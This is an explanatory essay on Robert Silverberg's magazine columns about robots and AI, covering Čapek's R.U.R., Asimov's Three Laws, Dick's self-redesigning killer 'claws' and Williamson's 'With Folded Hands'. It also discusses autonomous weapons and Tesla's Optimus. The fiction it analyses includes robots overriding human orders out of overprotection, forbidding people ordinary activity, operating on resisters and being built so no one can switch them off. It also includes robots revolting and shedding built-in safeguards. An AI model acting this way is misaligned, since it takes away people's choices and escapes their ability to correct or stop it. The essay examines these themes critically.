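# Robert Silverberg's "Reflections" columns on robots, computers and artificial intelligence

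## The column and its history of the robot

Robert Silverberg (born 1935) is an American science fiction writer who has written a regular opinion column for science fiction magazines since 1978. The column now runs in *Asimov's Science Fiction* under the title Reflections, and its subjects have included trilobites, cuneiform, cloning and the work of H. P. Lovecraft. A few instalments concern robots, computers and artificial intelligence, and in most of those Silverberg compares an old story with a new machine.

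Science fiction readers listen to Silverberg partly because of his long career in the genre. He grew up in Brooklyn and studied at Columbia, and in 1956 members of the World Science Fiction Convention voted him the Hugo Award for best new writer. His early output was enormous, but SF Encyclopedia's entry *Silverberg, Robert* rates some of the 1950s work as competent but routine, and notes that he all but left the field when the magazine market shrank in 1959. His reputation rests on the novels he wrote after returning in the 1960s, such as *Dying Inside* and *The World Inside*. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America named him a Grand Master in 2004. The biographical note on Barnes & Noble's *Robots through the Ages* page adds that he has attended every Hugo ceremony since the first, in 1953, and has edited forty-eight anthologies.

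Silverberg has written robot fiction himself. "Good News from the Vatican" (1971), in which tourists in Rome wait for the cardinals to elect a robot pope, won a Nebula, the award that professional science fiction writers give. With Isaac Asimov, for whom the magazine is named, he wrote the novel *The Positronic Man*, about a robot who wants the law to recognise him as human. He writes about robots as a fiction writer who knew many of the authors he discusses, not as an engineer.

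### Five decades of a column

Silverberg told the column's history in "Advertisements for Myself, Again", his piece for the September/October 2023 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*. He began the column in 1978 for *Galileo*, a magazine that soon folded. He took it to *Amazing Stories*, the oldest science fiction magazine, in 1981, and to *Asimov's* in 1994, where he took over the space Asimov had filled until his death. He put the total at nearly four hundred issues, with four pages in each, and described the column as "a kind of ongoing autobiography of my life and mind". It covers his travels, his computer problems and his meetings with other writers.

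Some of his figures are imprecise. He writes that he has produced the column every month since 1994, but the magazine has come out every two months since 2017. He also says that his first collection, *Reflections and Refractions* (1997), has essays going back to 1973. That is five years before the date he gives for the column's start, so a few of the book's eighty-seven pieces must come from outside the series. A second collection, *Musings and Meditations*, has about ninety more from 1995 to 2010. In 2023 he conceded that advances in science and technology had made some of the older columns outdated, but he still recommended them.

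Machines are a minor subject of the column. The online archive of Asimov's Science Fiction, *Editorials by Sheila Williams*, also lists 174 of Silverberg's columns, from January 2005 to January/February 2026. Six have a robot, an android, a computer or a search engine in the title: "The Antikythera Computer" (January 2010), "Borges, Leinster, Google" (April/May 2014), "Non-Asimovian Robots" (December 2015), "Do Androids Dream of Electric Cats?" (November/December 2018), "Do Androids Dream of Electric Popes?" (March/April 2020) and "One Hundred Years of Robots" (January/February 2021). Two more refer to the titles of famous stories about machines. "A Logic Named Will" (December 2008) echoes Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", and "With Folded Hands..." (November/December 2024) repeats the title of a story by Jack Williamson. These eight make up about one in twenty of the columns listed.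 Twice as many titles begin with "Rereading" and the name of an older author.

Counting titles is a crude method, because a column about a machine can have a title that gives no hint of it. But even if the true number were double, roughly nine columns in ten would be about something else. Silverberg never selected the machine columns as a group, so there is little reason to expect them to be as consistent as a treatise. They appeared years apart, and each had to entertain readers who might have seen none of the others.

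The column was still running in 2026, when Silverberg was 91. Asimov's Science Fiction's *Table of Contents* (2026) for March/April lists a column titled "Round-Robin". For July/August, according to the magazine's *Current Issue Highlights* (2026), he adapted one of his old introductions into "One Thing Happens", on what makes a satisfactory short story. *Next Issue* (2026) announced the September/October column, a reminiscence titled "Starting Out". Another columnist, James Patrick Kelly, wrote about chatbots in that issue, in a piece on friendship with AI.

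### Brass, clay and flesh

"One Hundred Years of Robots" came out a century after Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", was first performed in Prague in 1921. It is short even by the column's standards. The contents list in Larque Press' *Asimov's Jan/Feb 2021* (2021) shows it starting on page 6 and a poem following on page 9. Centauri (2022), a reader who logged the issue on Goodreads, enjoyed it for its history of how machines came to be called "robots".

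Silverberg surveyed a longer stretch of that history in his introduction to *Robots Through the Ages* (2023), an anthology that he edited with Bryan Thomas Schmidt. The introduction is not a Reflections column. Oleksandr Zholud, one of the reviewers on Goodreads' *Robots Through the Ages* page, gives its outline: Silverberg begins with Talos, goes on to the golem and to Frankenstein's creature, and then turns to the fiction that followed *R.U.R.*

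Talos is a man of brass whom the god Hephaestus made to guard Crete. In the *Argonautica*, the Greek epic about Jason's voyage, he keeps ships away by throwing rocks at them until the sorceress Medea bewitches him. He then grazes his ankle, where his one vein lies close to the surface, and bleeds to death. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with sacred letters, in the best-known version to protect the Jews of Prague. Frankenstein's creature, in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, is made of flesh that a student collected from graves and slaughterhouses. All three ancestors of the robot have an artificial body and a maker who cannot count on controlling it, though the second point fits Talos least well, since he does his job until a stranger tricks him.

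The publisher's description of the anthology, on Bryan Thomas Schmidt's *Robots Through The Ages* page, reaches back further, to the golden statues with minds of their own that Hephaestus builds in the *Iliad*. The description is publisher's copy, so it isn't evidence of Silverberg's opinion, but he and Schmidt did choose the stories. Publishers Weekly's review describes their order as largely chronological, with Ambrose Bierce's 1899 tale of a chess-playing automaton as the oldest entry. Bierce's story, in which the machine loses its temper, predates the word "robot" by two decades. The book also includes Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety". It has no story by Asimov, who appears only as a character in a Connie Willis comedy in which a group of robots ask him to do away with his own laws. Austin Beeman, another reviewer on Goodreads, thought the omission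 meant that newcomers would have to look elsewhere for the greatest robot stories.

One column title refers to a different ancestor of the robot, a machine that only calculates. According to the bibliographic record in Author Wars' *The Antikythera Computer*, the column appeared in January 2010 and was collected in *Musings and Meditations*. The object in its title came from a Roman merchant ship that sank off the Greek island of Antikythera in the first century BC. Sponge divers found the wreck in 1900. As Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* explains, the device modelled the motion of the Moon and predicted eclipses. Its user turned a handle, and bronze gears moved pointers around dials. The Moon's speed across the sky varies, and the maker reproduced this with a pin on one gear that slides in a slot on another. The second gear's centre is slightly offset from the first's,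 so it speeds up and slows down as it turns.

The Antikythera mechanism can fairly be called a computer in that it carries out a fixed calculation, though its user could not give it a different one, as the user of a modern computer can. It also differs from most early machinery of comparable ingenuity, which did not calculate answers. Roger Clarke, a specialist in information technology who has written on Asimov's laws, observes that the automata of earlier centuries served mainly to entertain, and that such machines took on useful work only in the twentieth century. Fiction about machines later split in much the same way as the ancient examples, between artificial workers, like the guard Talos, and artificial brains, like the mechanism. Silverberg has written about both.

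### Čapek's living robots

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots") is set in an island factory. An old scientist, Rossum, has discovered a substance that behaves like living matter and has tried to make a man from it. His nephew, an engineer, sees a business opportunity. He keeps only what a worker needs in order to work, and the result is the Robot, a simplified human being without wishes or feelings. The factory makes Robots by the hundred thousand. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, stresses in its account of the play that they are organic, not mechanical.

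Čapek gives the revolt a humane cause. Helena, a visitor who wants to free the Robots, marries the factory's manager and stays. Over the next ten years she persuades a scientist to make some Robots more like people, while governments elsewhere arm Robots as soldiers. People, with nothing left to do, stop having children. The altered Robots come to resent their masters and lead the others in revolt. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But Helena has already burned Rossum's recipe, so the Robots cannot make more of themselves. At the end Alquist finds two Robots who are each willing to die for the other, and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

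Čapek saw the play as an attack on scientific and industrial pride. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes Čapek's remark to the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Jordan connects this with Čapek's horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War.

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Karel Čapek credited it to his brother Josef, a painter, in a newspaper piece of December 1933 reproduced in *The Robot Story* (Horáková and Kelemen, 2008). Karel had thought of calling his artificial workers *labori* but found the word bookish. Josef, at his easel with a brush in his mouth, told him to call them robots. Clarke says the word appeared earlier, in a short story Čapek wrote in 1918. The accounts conflict, because Karel was still looking for a name for the workers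 in his play when the brothers spoke. Čapek's anecdote is polished and was written more than ten years after the event, but it deserves more weight because he was there.

In 1928 the Society of Model Engineers opened its London exhibition with Eric, an aluminium figure that could stand up and deliver a speech, and that had the letters R.U.R. across its chest. Most people now thought of a robot as a man of metal. Čapek protested in the Prague newspaper *Lidové noviny* in 1935, in a statement that Ćirković (2021) discusses in *Robot at 100*, an essay for the play's centenary. Čapek insisted that he had been thinking of chemistry and biology, not sheet metal and cogwheels. He rejected with horror the idea that a metal contraption could replace a human being, or that wiring could give rise to life, love or rebellion. In his opinion, the public had wanted mechanical robots because it believed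 in machines more than in life.

What the Robots are made of matters to Čapek's story. They can rebel because they are alive, and for the same reason an audience can ask whether anyone had the right to make and sell them. If they were clockwork, that question would give way to the practical one of whether the machines will do what their owner intends. Silverberg's history, as Zholud reports it, puts brass and flesh robots in a single line of descent. There is a good case for this, because if a robot is an artificial worker, its material is a detail, and Talos and Rossum's products belong in one family. Čapek would reply that the material determines what the worker can suffer and want. Later writers weakened that reply by giving metal robots minds and wishes, which Čapek thought absurd but readers accepted without much trouble.

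### The Three Laws

The most influential of those later writers was Asimov. His robots are metal and are built not to revolt. In his first robot story, published in 1940 and now known as "Robbie", a father defends the family's robot nursemaid to his worried wife by saying that it was made so that it cannot help being kind. Asimov developed that remark into a system over the next two years.

In plain words, the Three Laws of Robotics are these:

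1. A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by and let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The order of the laws matters as much as their content. A robot ordered to stand still must move if a child is about to fall, because preventing harm outranks obedience. Obedience in turn outranks survival, so a robot must walk into a furnace if ordered to, unless its destruction would leave somebody in danger. The second half of the First Law is the demanding part, because it obliges a robot to intervene even without an order.

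Silverberg (2015), in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, the online text of "Non-Asimovian Robots", dates the laws to December 1940. He writes that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, suggested them in general form, and that Asimov then made them explicit for "Runaround", which Campbell published in 1942. Asimov, however, credited Campbell with the laws, and Campbell maintained that he had only picked out what was already in Asimov's stories. "Robbie" gives Campbell's version some support, because the father's remark was in print before the two men's conversation.

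Asimov said that he devised the laws to counter what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that any artificial being must turn on its maker. The SF Encyclopedia finds little sign of this fear in the robot stories that magazines were printing at the time. F. Orlin Tremaine in February 1940 and Ray Cummings in March 1941 both wrote of robots that sacrifice themselves for others, and in Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (October 1940) the robot is superior to the humans around it. Other writers, then, also imagined robots that people could trust. Asimov's contribution was to write down the rules meant to make them trustworthy, in a form exact enough for readers to look for gaps.

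## Whether built-in rules can keep robots from harming people

"Non-Asimovian Robots", Silverberg's column for December 2015, is about robots that have no such rules. Silverberg opens it like an exam, with an assignment to "compare and contrast" the Three Laws and a passage from "Second Variety", a 1953 novella by the American writer Philip K. Dick in which small robots called claws hunt soldiers after a nuclear war.

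In the passage, a metal sphere with two spinning blades chases a Russian soldier up a hill. He shoots it to pieces and fires at a second, but a third leaps up his legs to his shoulder and cuts his throat. The First Law would have stopped an Asimov robot from doing this. The spheres also lack anything like the Third Law's self-preservation, and they win because their side can lose several machines to kill one man.

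Silverberg calls the claws in Dick's story "remote-controlled", which understates their independence. A remote-controlled weapon has an operator who picks the target and can answer for it, but nobody steers the claws. *Second Variety 1953* (2018), a blogger's review, rightly stresses that their makers programmed them to manufacture and improve themselves, so the characters made no real decisions about them after starting the factories.

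Silverberg had used Asimov's name in a title once before, in "Calling Dr. Asimov!" (September 2010). That title doesn't show what he thought of the Laws then, so we can't tell from it whether his opinion had changed by 2015. His 2015 comparison of the two authors is a good one because both have a serious case.

### Asimov's case: a robot is a tool

As a teenager, Asimov came across robots in the pulp magazines that his family sold in their Brooklyn candy store. According to Inside Science, the drawings showed robots turning on their creators, usually while threatening a scantily clad woman. He tired of this plot and, in a passage that Clarke quotes, described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay he added that a robot should not be sympathetic merely because it happened to be nice, but "should be engineered to meet certain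 safety standards as any other machine should".

This argument is stronger than it may look, because the safeguards in ordinary tools don't depend on anyone's good character. A knife has a handle, a pressure cooker has a valve and a house has fuses. In 1981 Asimov argued that the Three Laws only restate what people want from any tool, which is that it be safe to use, do its job and last. A robot can do more than a pressure cooker, so it needs more elaborate safeguards. Those safeguards may fail, but that is a reason to improve them, just as people keep fuses in their houses even though fuses don't prevent every fire.

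But Asimov spent years writing stories in which the Laws go wrong. Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017) uses the example of "Runaround", in which two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. A gas near the selenium could destroy him, so he retreats until the danger recedes, then turns back towards the selenium, and ends up circling.

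Asimov explains Speedy's circling by having the Laws act more like forces of varying strength than a strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would walk into the gas, because obedience outranks survival. But the man gave the order casually, so it pulls on Speedy only weakly, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot was expensive. The pull of the order is constant, while the push of the danger grows as he gets closer, so he circles at the distance where the two are equal. One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat, because a human life in danger outweighs both.

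Asimov could fairly call this a good way for a safeguard to fail, since Speedy hurts nobody and the engineers learn something about casual orders. In most of the early robot stories, a robot behaves strangely, and a specialist works out which Law is responsible and fixes the problem. Murphy and Woods (2009) object in *Beyond Asimov* that most of the stories assume a robot with the perception and reasoning of a child, and that even these robots, though "logical", often fail to do the right thing because of the particular situation. Part of this objection has weakened since 2009, because current language models can explain what would count as harm in most everyday situations, but a robot that understands harm may still not know who is standing behind a door.

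A worse problem for Asimov appears in his own "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Workers at a space station must sometimes expose themselves briefly to mild radiation, and the robots keep dragging them out because the First Law requires them to prevent harm. This slows down the work, so the employer orders a few robots without that half of the Law, even though the engineers know how to build all of it. These robots still may not injure anyone, but they may let someone come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, since it would know it was quick enough to catch the weight and so would not count the drop as an injury, and could then decide not to catch it.

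### Dick's case: killing is the job

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) begins with a war that one side has almost lost. That side's government has fled to the Moon, and its engineers build robots called claws as a last resort. Its soldiers on Earth wear a wrist tab whose radiation keeps the claws away. The claws turn the war around. Underground factories build them without human supervision and start to produce new models.

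Major Hendricks, an officer on the side that built the claws, sets out to negotiate with the Russians and lets a small boy with a teddy bear walk beside him. Russian soldiers shoot the boy, and Hendricks sees metal parts inside. Another model looks like a wounded soldier who begs for help. The wrist tabs have no effect on the new models. The survivors know there is at least one more variety they have not identified. One of them, Klaus, kills a comrade called Rudi because he suspects Rudi belongs to it. Rudi was human, and Klaus later proves to be a claw. Hendricks, badly hurt, gives a woman called Tasso the only rocket and directions to the Moon Base, then finds out that she is the second variety. Just before he dies, he notices that the other Tassos carry bombs made for use against claws, which means the machines have begun to arm against each other.

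Part of Dick's case, that people at war will build machines to kill, has support outside fiction. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, gives three reasons why the Laws have so little to do with real robots. They are a plot device, no technology can yet build them into a machine, and the armed forces, which pay for much of the research, want the reverse of all three Laws. The armed forces want robots that can kill, that ignore orders from the wrong people, and that don't protect themselves. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer reaches the same conclusion in *On Laws of Robotics*. He argues that there will never be a general law against harming human beings, because the people who provide the money are looking for ways to harm the other side.

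A knife's handle protects the person holding the knife, but not anyone the knife is used against. By that standard the early claws are well-designed tools, because the wrist tab makes them safe for the side that uses them. The First Law goes much further and protects every human being, including the enemy. Asimov's comparison with handles and fuses doesn't support that, so he needs a separate argument.

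Dick also suggests that machines which design their successors will stop serving their makers' purposes. He never explains how the factories choose a design, but suppose they keep whatever kills more soldiers. A machine that looks like a crying child can get into a bunker that a bladed sphere can't, so the machines come to look human. The tab is a restriction that the first engineers added, and it doesn't help a claw kill. A model that ignores it can kill more people, so the factories would favor that model. After enough rounds the safeguard would be gone, without the machines ever coming to resent people as Čapek's Robots do.

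This part of the case is weaker than the part about war because it assumes that nobody checks the designs. If an officer had to approve each new model, a robot child that ignored the tabs would never have left the factory. Dick would have to answer that people who are losing a war don't wait for approvals, which is plausible enough. But then the trouble begins with a choice people made under pressure, well before any machine redesigned itself.

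### A weapon that picks its own target

In the *Science* editorial *Robot Ethics*, Sawyer discussed a 2007 strike by an armed drone and the instinctive feeling that it had crossed a threshold. Armed drones then still had human operators, and a machine that chooses for itself is a harder case. For example, a commander might order an autonomous armed aircraft with the Three Laws to patrol a valley and destroy any enemy vehicle it finds, and the aircraft might then spot a truck with two soldiers inside.

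Destroying the truck would kill two people, and the First Law outranks the order, so the aircraft must hold its fire. The Laws have worked as intended, but the army can't use the aircraft as a weapon against people. To change that, the army could remove the First Law, which would make the aircraft like one of Dick's claws. Or it could keep the Law and give the aircraft false information, for example that enemy trucks have no people in them. The Law would then not stop it from firing. Asimov recognised this problem in his novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), in which a detective realises that a robot warship would attack crewed ships if its builders convinced it that they were empty.

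The order to prevent harm makes the problem worse. Suppose the two soldiers are about to shell a village. If the aircraft fires, it injures human beings, and if it doesn't, it allows human beings to come to harm. Either way it breaks the First Law, which has no instruction for weighing two lives against thirty. Asimov eventually added a "Zeroth Law" that puts humanity as a whole above any individual. That would let a robot kill for the greater good, but only if it could work out what the greater good was, a judgement the original Laws didn't require.

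The First Law fails in this example because the buyer doesn't want it, it depends on whom the machine classifies as human, and its two halves can conflict.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has tried to write rules that an army might accept. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, recommended Arkin's 117-page report as fascinating. Arkin gives up the ban on killing and aims for a robot that kills only when the laws of war permit it. A component he calls an ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon. It blocks any shot that the rules forbid and lets a permitted shot through only if the mission requires it. Arkin's best argument is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, which would mean dropping the Third Law. A frightened soldier may shoot first at a figure in a doorway, but a robot can wait and see,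 even if the army loses the robot as a result.

Arkin describes his proposals as very preliminary, and they share a weakness with the First Law. The governor can only judge what the sensors report. In an invented example, the valley contains 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them military. The recognition software correctly identifies 9 of the 10 military vehicles, but it also mistakes 2 per cent of the 990 civilian ones, or about 20, for military vehicles. The aircraft would therefore attack about 29 vehicles, about 20 of them civilian. The governor would approve every attack because the software had labelled each vehicle "military". A better rule would not help, but better sensors would, and so would a commander who refused to send the aircraft into a valley full of civilian traffic.

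### The rules or the people

Asimov and Dick disagree most deeply about where the danger comes from. Engineers can reduce the danger from badly written rules by writing better ones, but if the danger comes from the people who decide what to build, better rules will protect only those whom the builders already meant to protect. Singer says the bigger issue is the ethics of the people behind the machines. Murphy and Woods apply the same idea in their replacement for the First Law, which puts no duty on the robot. It forbids people to deploy a robot unless the people and machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

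Asimov has a reasonable answer, which is that a built-in rule is itself a human decision, and one that lasts. A company that installs the First Law at the factory has ruled out harm before any owner loses his temper. In Asimov's stories, the company does this because the public is too afraid of robots to tolerate them without the Laws. That motive is realistic for household machines, whose buyers are also their most likely victims, but not for weapons, whose victims have no say in the purchase. Dick's side is therefore stronger on war, and Asimov's on machines that people buy for themselves.

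Recent practice fits that division fairly well. Asimov's robots have their principles in what Deseret News (2026) calls their "foundational programming". The companies that make AI models write principles in ordinary prose and train models to follow them. The first version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, was published in May 2024 and set an order of priority, as the Three Laws do. OpenAI's rules came before the instructions of developers who built products on the model, and developers' instructions came before users'. For weapons, governments have talked about binding the users. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover armed aircraft like the one in the valley. This supports the contrast Silverberg drew in 2015, since some builders are working on safeguards while others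 still have to be persuaded to accept any. It fits his word "remote-controlled" less well, because nobody would need such an agreement if every weapon were sure to have a person at the controls.

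## Robots that serve too well and take over human work

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands...", an inventor builds robots to look after people, whereas the army in "Second Variety" wanted machines that kill. Williamson's robots look after people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Silverberg borrowed the story's title for his column in the November/December 2024 issue of *Asimov's*. According to a published summary of the column, he calls the story "probably the best story ever written about robots" and says that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus Generation 2, has made Williamson's robots real, along with the worst things about them.

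In a Goodreads review of *Asimov's Science Fiction, November/December 2024*, Oleksandr Zholud sums up the column as the question of whether we will end up in Williamson's story if AI works in our place. Zholud thought that unlikely and gave the column three stars. The column's title has a question mark on Goodreads but not on the magazine's *Archives* page. If the question mark is Silverberg's, he was raising a possibility more than making a forecast.

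Other reviewers share his literary verdict. When he and Schmidt reprinted the story in their 2023 anthology, the Publishers Weekly reviewer found it the most chilling in the book. Asimov Reviews' *Robots*, a review of a different anthology with Asimov's name on it, faults that book for leaving out the story, which it calls perhaps the best robot story ever written.

### An overprotected child

Williamson (1908–2006) wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him think that inventions built with the best intentions might end in disaster. He had an old fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand gravity and temperatures that the man could not. Rereading it, he felt how inferior people were to their machines, and he wrote down his theme: "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

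Much later he noticed another source. He had spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico. His father had built a crib, and his mother, who was terrified of the place, kept him in it long after he needed to crawl on the floor. In a 1991 interview he called the crib a psychological prison. He said he could not hate the people who kept him in it, because he loved them.

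*Astounding* published Williamson's story in July 1947, four months after Asimov's "Little Lost Robot". SF Encyclopedia connects both with the suspicion of technology that followed the atomic bomb. They also start from nearly the same problem, robots that protect people too zealously. The employer in Asimov's story can order a few robots with a weaker First Law, but nobody in Williamson's story can do this.

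### From one instruction to folded hands

Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) follows Underhill, who sells simple household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home, he discovers that small black robots who call themselves humanoids have opened a competing shop. By the next day they are all over town. They explain that they follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They go on to take over every part of human life, mostly as a result of following that directive.

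The humanoids work for free because their directive covers people in general, and if they charged a fee they would fail to serve anyone who couldn't pay. They replace the police and the bank tellers. Nobody forbids Underhill to trade, but his business fails because he can't sell a worse machine when a better one is free.

The humanoids then start forbidding people to do things for themselves. Suppose a man wants to clean his own gutters, and the chance of a bad fall is one in ten thousand. He may think the satisfaction of doing the job is worth the risk. But a humanoid ordered to guard him will stop him, because he faces no risk if it climbs the ladder instead. It will make the same decision about almost any task, since it doesn't consider what he gets out of doing things himself. People are therefore allowed to do less as the humanoids become able to do more. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*,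 a review of an edition that includes the story, says that they forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

The man cannot make the humanoid leave him alone by ordering it to. The directive also requires obedience, but Williamson's robots, like Asimov's, put protection first.

Taking away the man's ladder keeps him safe but makes him miserable, and misery is a kind of harm too. The humanoids could relieve it by giving the ladder back, but then he might fall. They forbid suicide, and they perform brain surgery on people who keep resisting, which leaves the patients content and still safe.

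The humanoids' inventor is Sledge, an old man whom Underhill's wife has taken in as a lodger, and even he can't stop them. Sixty years earlier, on a planet called Wing IV, he discovered a new physical force, which led to a war that ruined the planet. In his grief he built the humanoids to help people, and designed them so that no one could exploit them. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' base on Wing IV with a beam, but fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up with no memory of his past and says that he is happy. Then they drive Underhill home, and he sits with his hands folded.

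Once the robots are capable enough, the free service, the failed businesses and the prohibitions follow from the directive. The surgery follows only if harm means unhappiness and cutting into a healthy person's brain against his will doesn't count as harm. Sledge's decision to make the humanoids invulnerable was separate from the directive. There was a decent reason for it, but without it somebody could have switched them off on the day they arrived.

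Williamson's original story gives people no way to escape the robots. For the sequel, published in book form in 1949 as *The Humanoids*, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, asked for an ending in which people defeat the robots. Williamson had to give the human characters psychic powers to make that possible.

### Losing a job and losing a choice

Underhill loses his business through competition and his freedom through force. Either loss can happen without the other, since an heir with no job may be completely free and a conscript has work but very little freedom.

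Critics have mostly written about the story's treatment of freedom. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to earlier fiction about kindly robots. His emphasis on liberty is unsurprising, since he was writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018, but the plot supports him. The humanoids provide for everyone, so Underhill's ruin never threatens to leave him poor. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* makes a related point about Asimov, who attributed the fear of robots to ignorance and superstition. Williamson found a fear that a well-informed person could hold, that robots will be too eager to help.

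According to Zholud, Silverberg begins with machines taking over our jobs and has us end up where Underhill did. One line from a reviewer is weak evidence of how much space Silverberg gave to the loss of work and how much to the loss of freedom. In any case, the step from the first loss to the second needs an argument, because a machine can do a person's job without confining him to his house.

The humanoids themselves suggest how a town could drift from lost jobs to lost freedom. In a longer version of their directive, which a reviewer quotes on Goodreads, they add that "it is no longer necessary for men to care for themselves". People who stop caring for themselves forget how, and then find it hard to dismiss whoever cares for them. This could happen without anyone using force, but it would take far longer than it does in Two Rivers, and people would have time to change their minds.

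### The case for the servants

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has forecast the opposite. In 2022 he said that robots like Optimus would bring "a future where there is no poverty", a remark Michael Hiltzik quotes in a 2025 Jewish World Review column.

The sales pitch has a serious argument behind it. People do many jobs only for the money, such as scrubbing offices at night or lifting boxes until their backs give out. If machines did this work, goods would be cheaper and people would have more time for things they chose. Hardly anyone with a tap misses carrying water from a well. People who enjoy a chore, such as cleaning their gutters, could keep doing it if their robots let them. Some employers also can't find enough workers. Fortune (2024) reports that humanoid startups promise corporate managers a solution to labour shortages, among other things.

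The weak point is who would get the money. The roboticist Rodney Brooks mocks the belief that once machines have replaced human labour, "everyone will somehow, magically, be so rich". Williamson's humanoids serve everyone for free, but a Tesla robot would work for whoever bought it, and the buyer would keep what it earned. The warehouse worker it replaced would get cheaper goods but lose his wages. Whether he came out ahead would depend on taxes, pensions and who owned the robots, none of which better engineering would settle.

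The defenders have a stronger case on freedom, because Sledge's mistakes are fairly simple to fix. A designer can give the owner an off switch and can rank obedience above protection whenever an adult is risking only his own safety, so that the robot warns him once and then helps.

Williamson could reply with harder cases. A drunk man asks for his car keys, or a depressed woman asks for her sleeping pills, and the robot has to decide whether that person should be allowed to choose. Manufacturers would probably favor caution, since people blame them for injuries a robot allows but seldom for pleasures it prevents. Sledge also had a reason to leave out the off switch. Whoever controls the switch controls the robots, and he had already watched people turn one of his discoveries into a weapon. But he could have divided control of the humanoids among many people, much as some missile crews require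 two officers to each turn a key before a launch. So the objection that good design can limit such machines still holds, though the limits would take more thought than an off switch alone.

### Optimus and its rivals

When Silverberg's column came out, Optimus had done little in public. In September 2022 Tesla showed prototypes, one of which could walk around a stage. A year later the company released a video of the robot sorting blocks by colour and holding a yoga pose. On 13 December 2023 Musk posted the video of Generation 2, which was slimmer and had better hands. The video shows the robot walking, dancing and poaching an egg.

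A demonstration like this is weak evidence of usefulness, because the maker picks the task and the setting. In the eighteenth century the inventor Jaquet-Droz toured the courts of Europe with the Musician, a mechanical doll that made him rich. It played the organ but did no housework. According to The New Yorker's *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* (2026), its eyes followed its hands and its chest rose and fell as if it were breathing.

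The plans for humanoid robots are far larger than the demonstrations. Musk predicted in 2024 that Tesla would have Optimus in production for its own use by the end of 2025, and by then BMW had tested a robot from the startup Figure at a plant in South Carolina. In July 2025 Musk said that humanoid robots could eventually bring Tesla $30 trillion in revenue. At $20,000 each, the price of a home robot called Neo, Tesla would have to sell one and a half billion of them. Morgan Stanley expects total sales of humanoids to reach 900,000 in 2030 and more than a billion by 2050, which would require growth of about 42 per cent a year for twenty years. Investors seem willing to bet on such growth. American robotics startups raised nearly $2.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, up from $42.6 million in 2020.

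Neo, a household robot from 1X Technologies, comes closest to what the humanoids offered Underhill. It washes dishes and fetches snacks from the fridge, and 1X began taking preorders for it in late 2025. Figure has also introduced a household robot, the Figure 03.

A robot can put people out of work if it costs less than they do. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years and does two useful hours of housework a day. That is 3,650 hours at about $5.50 an hour, before electricity and repairs, and few American cleaners could live on that rate. But if the owner has to redo half the work, the cost per useful hour doubles.

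Some mistakes would be much more serious than that. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) quotes an example from James Vincent's reporting for *Harper's*, in which an owner asks for a cup of tea and the robot pours the boiling water into the baby's cup. Williamson's humanoids would never do this, and are dangerous because they protect people too well. Vincent worries about a robot that can't yet handle boiling water safely.

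In warehouses, humanoids have to compete with other machines. Crooked Timber's *Musk's last grift* (2025) points out that mobile warehouse robots carry loads that would topple a humanoid, and that four-legged robots are steadier on rough ground. It adds that people were still cheaper than any robot at complicated picking. That may soon change, because picking depends on vision and planning software, which is improving fast. The humanoid's trouble with heavy loads should last longer, since it comes from the robot's shape.

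Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, answers the objection about shape by arguing that people have designed buildings and tools for the human body, so a single robot with arms and legs could in principle do many different jobs in them. His argument is more persuasive for a house with stairs than for a warehouse with a flat floor. In both settings, Brooks warns, making a machine work for millions of customers is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen, whereas the fictional humanoids spread through Two Rivers in about a day.

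Silverberg's comparison therefore fits what Musk and Adcock hope to sell better than it fits their current robots. They want to sell a general servant in human form, and if they succeed, many people could lose their jobs as Underhill lost his. But an Optimus has an owner who can turn it off, and Williamson's ending depends on robots that nobody can turn off. Workers in 2026 have more reason to worry that employers will buy robots to save on wages than that robots will forbid them to do risky things such as climbing a ladder.

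### A companion and a pope

Silverberg had written about a gentler kind of artificial attendant in "The Days of Perky Vivienne" (February 2006). Vivienne was a flirtatious virtual companion sold by Artificial Life. The excerpt in Boing Boing's *Robert Silverberg on Philip K. Dick* (2006) focuses more on Dick than on the product. Silverberg thinks Dick's keen understanding of the real California around him was a greater gift than the dissolving realities critics usually admire, and that it let him foresee the "jangling, weirdly distorted place" that the world became.

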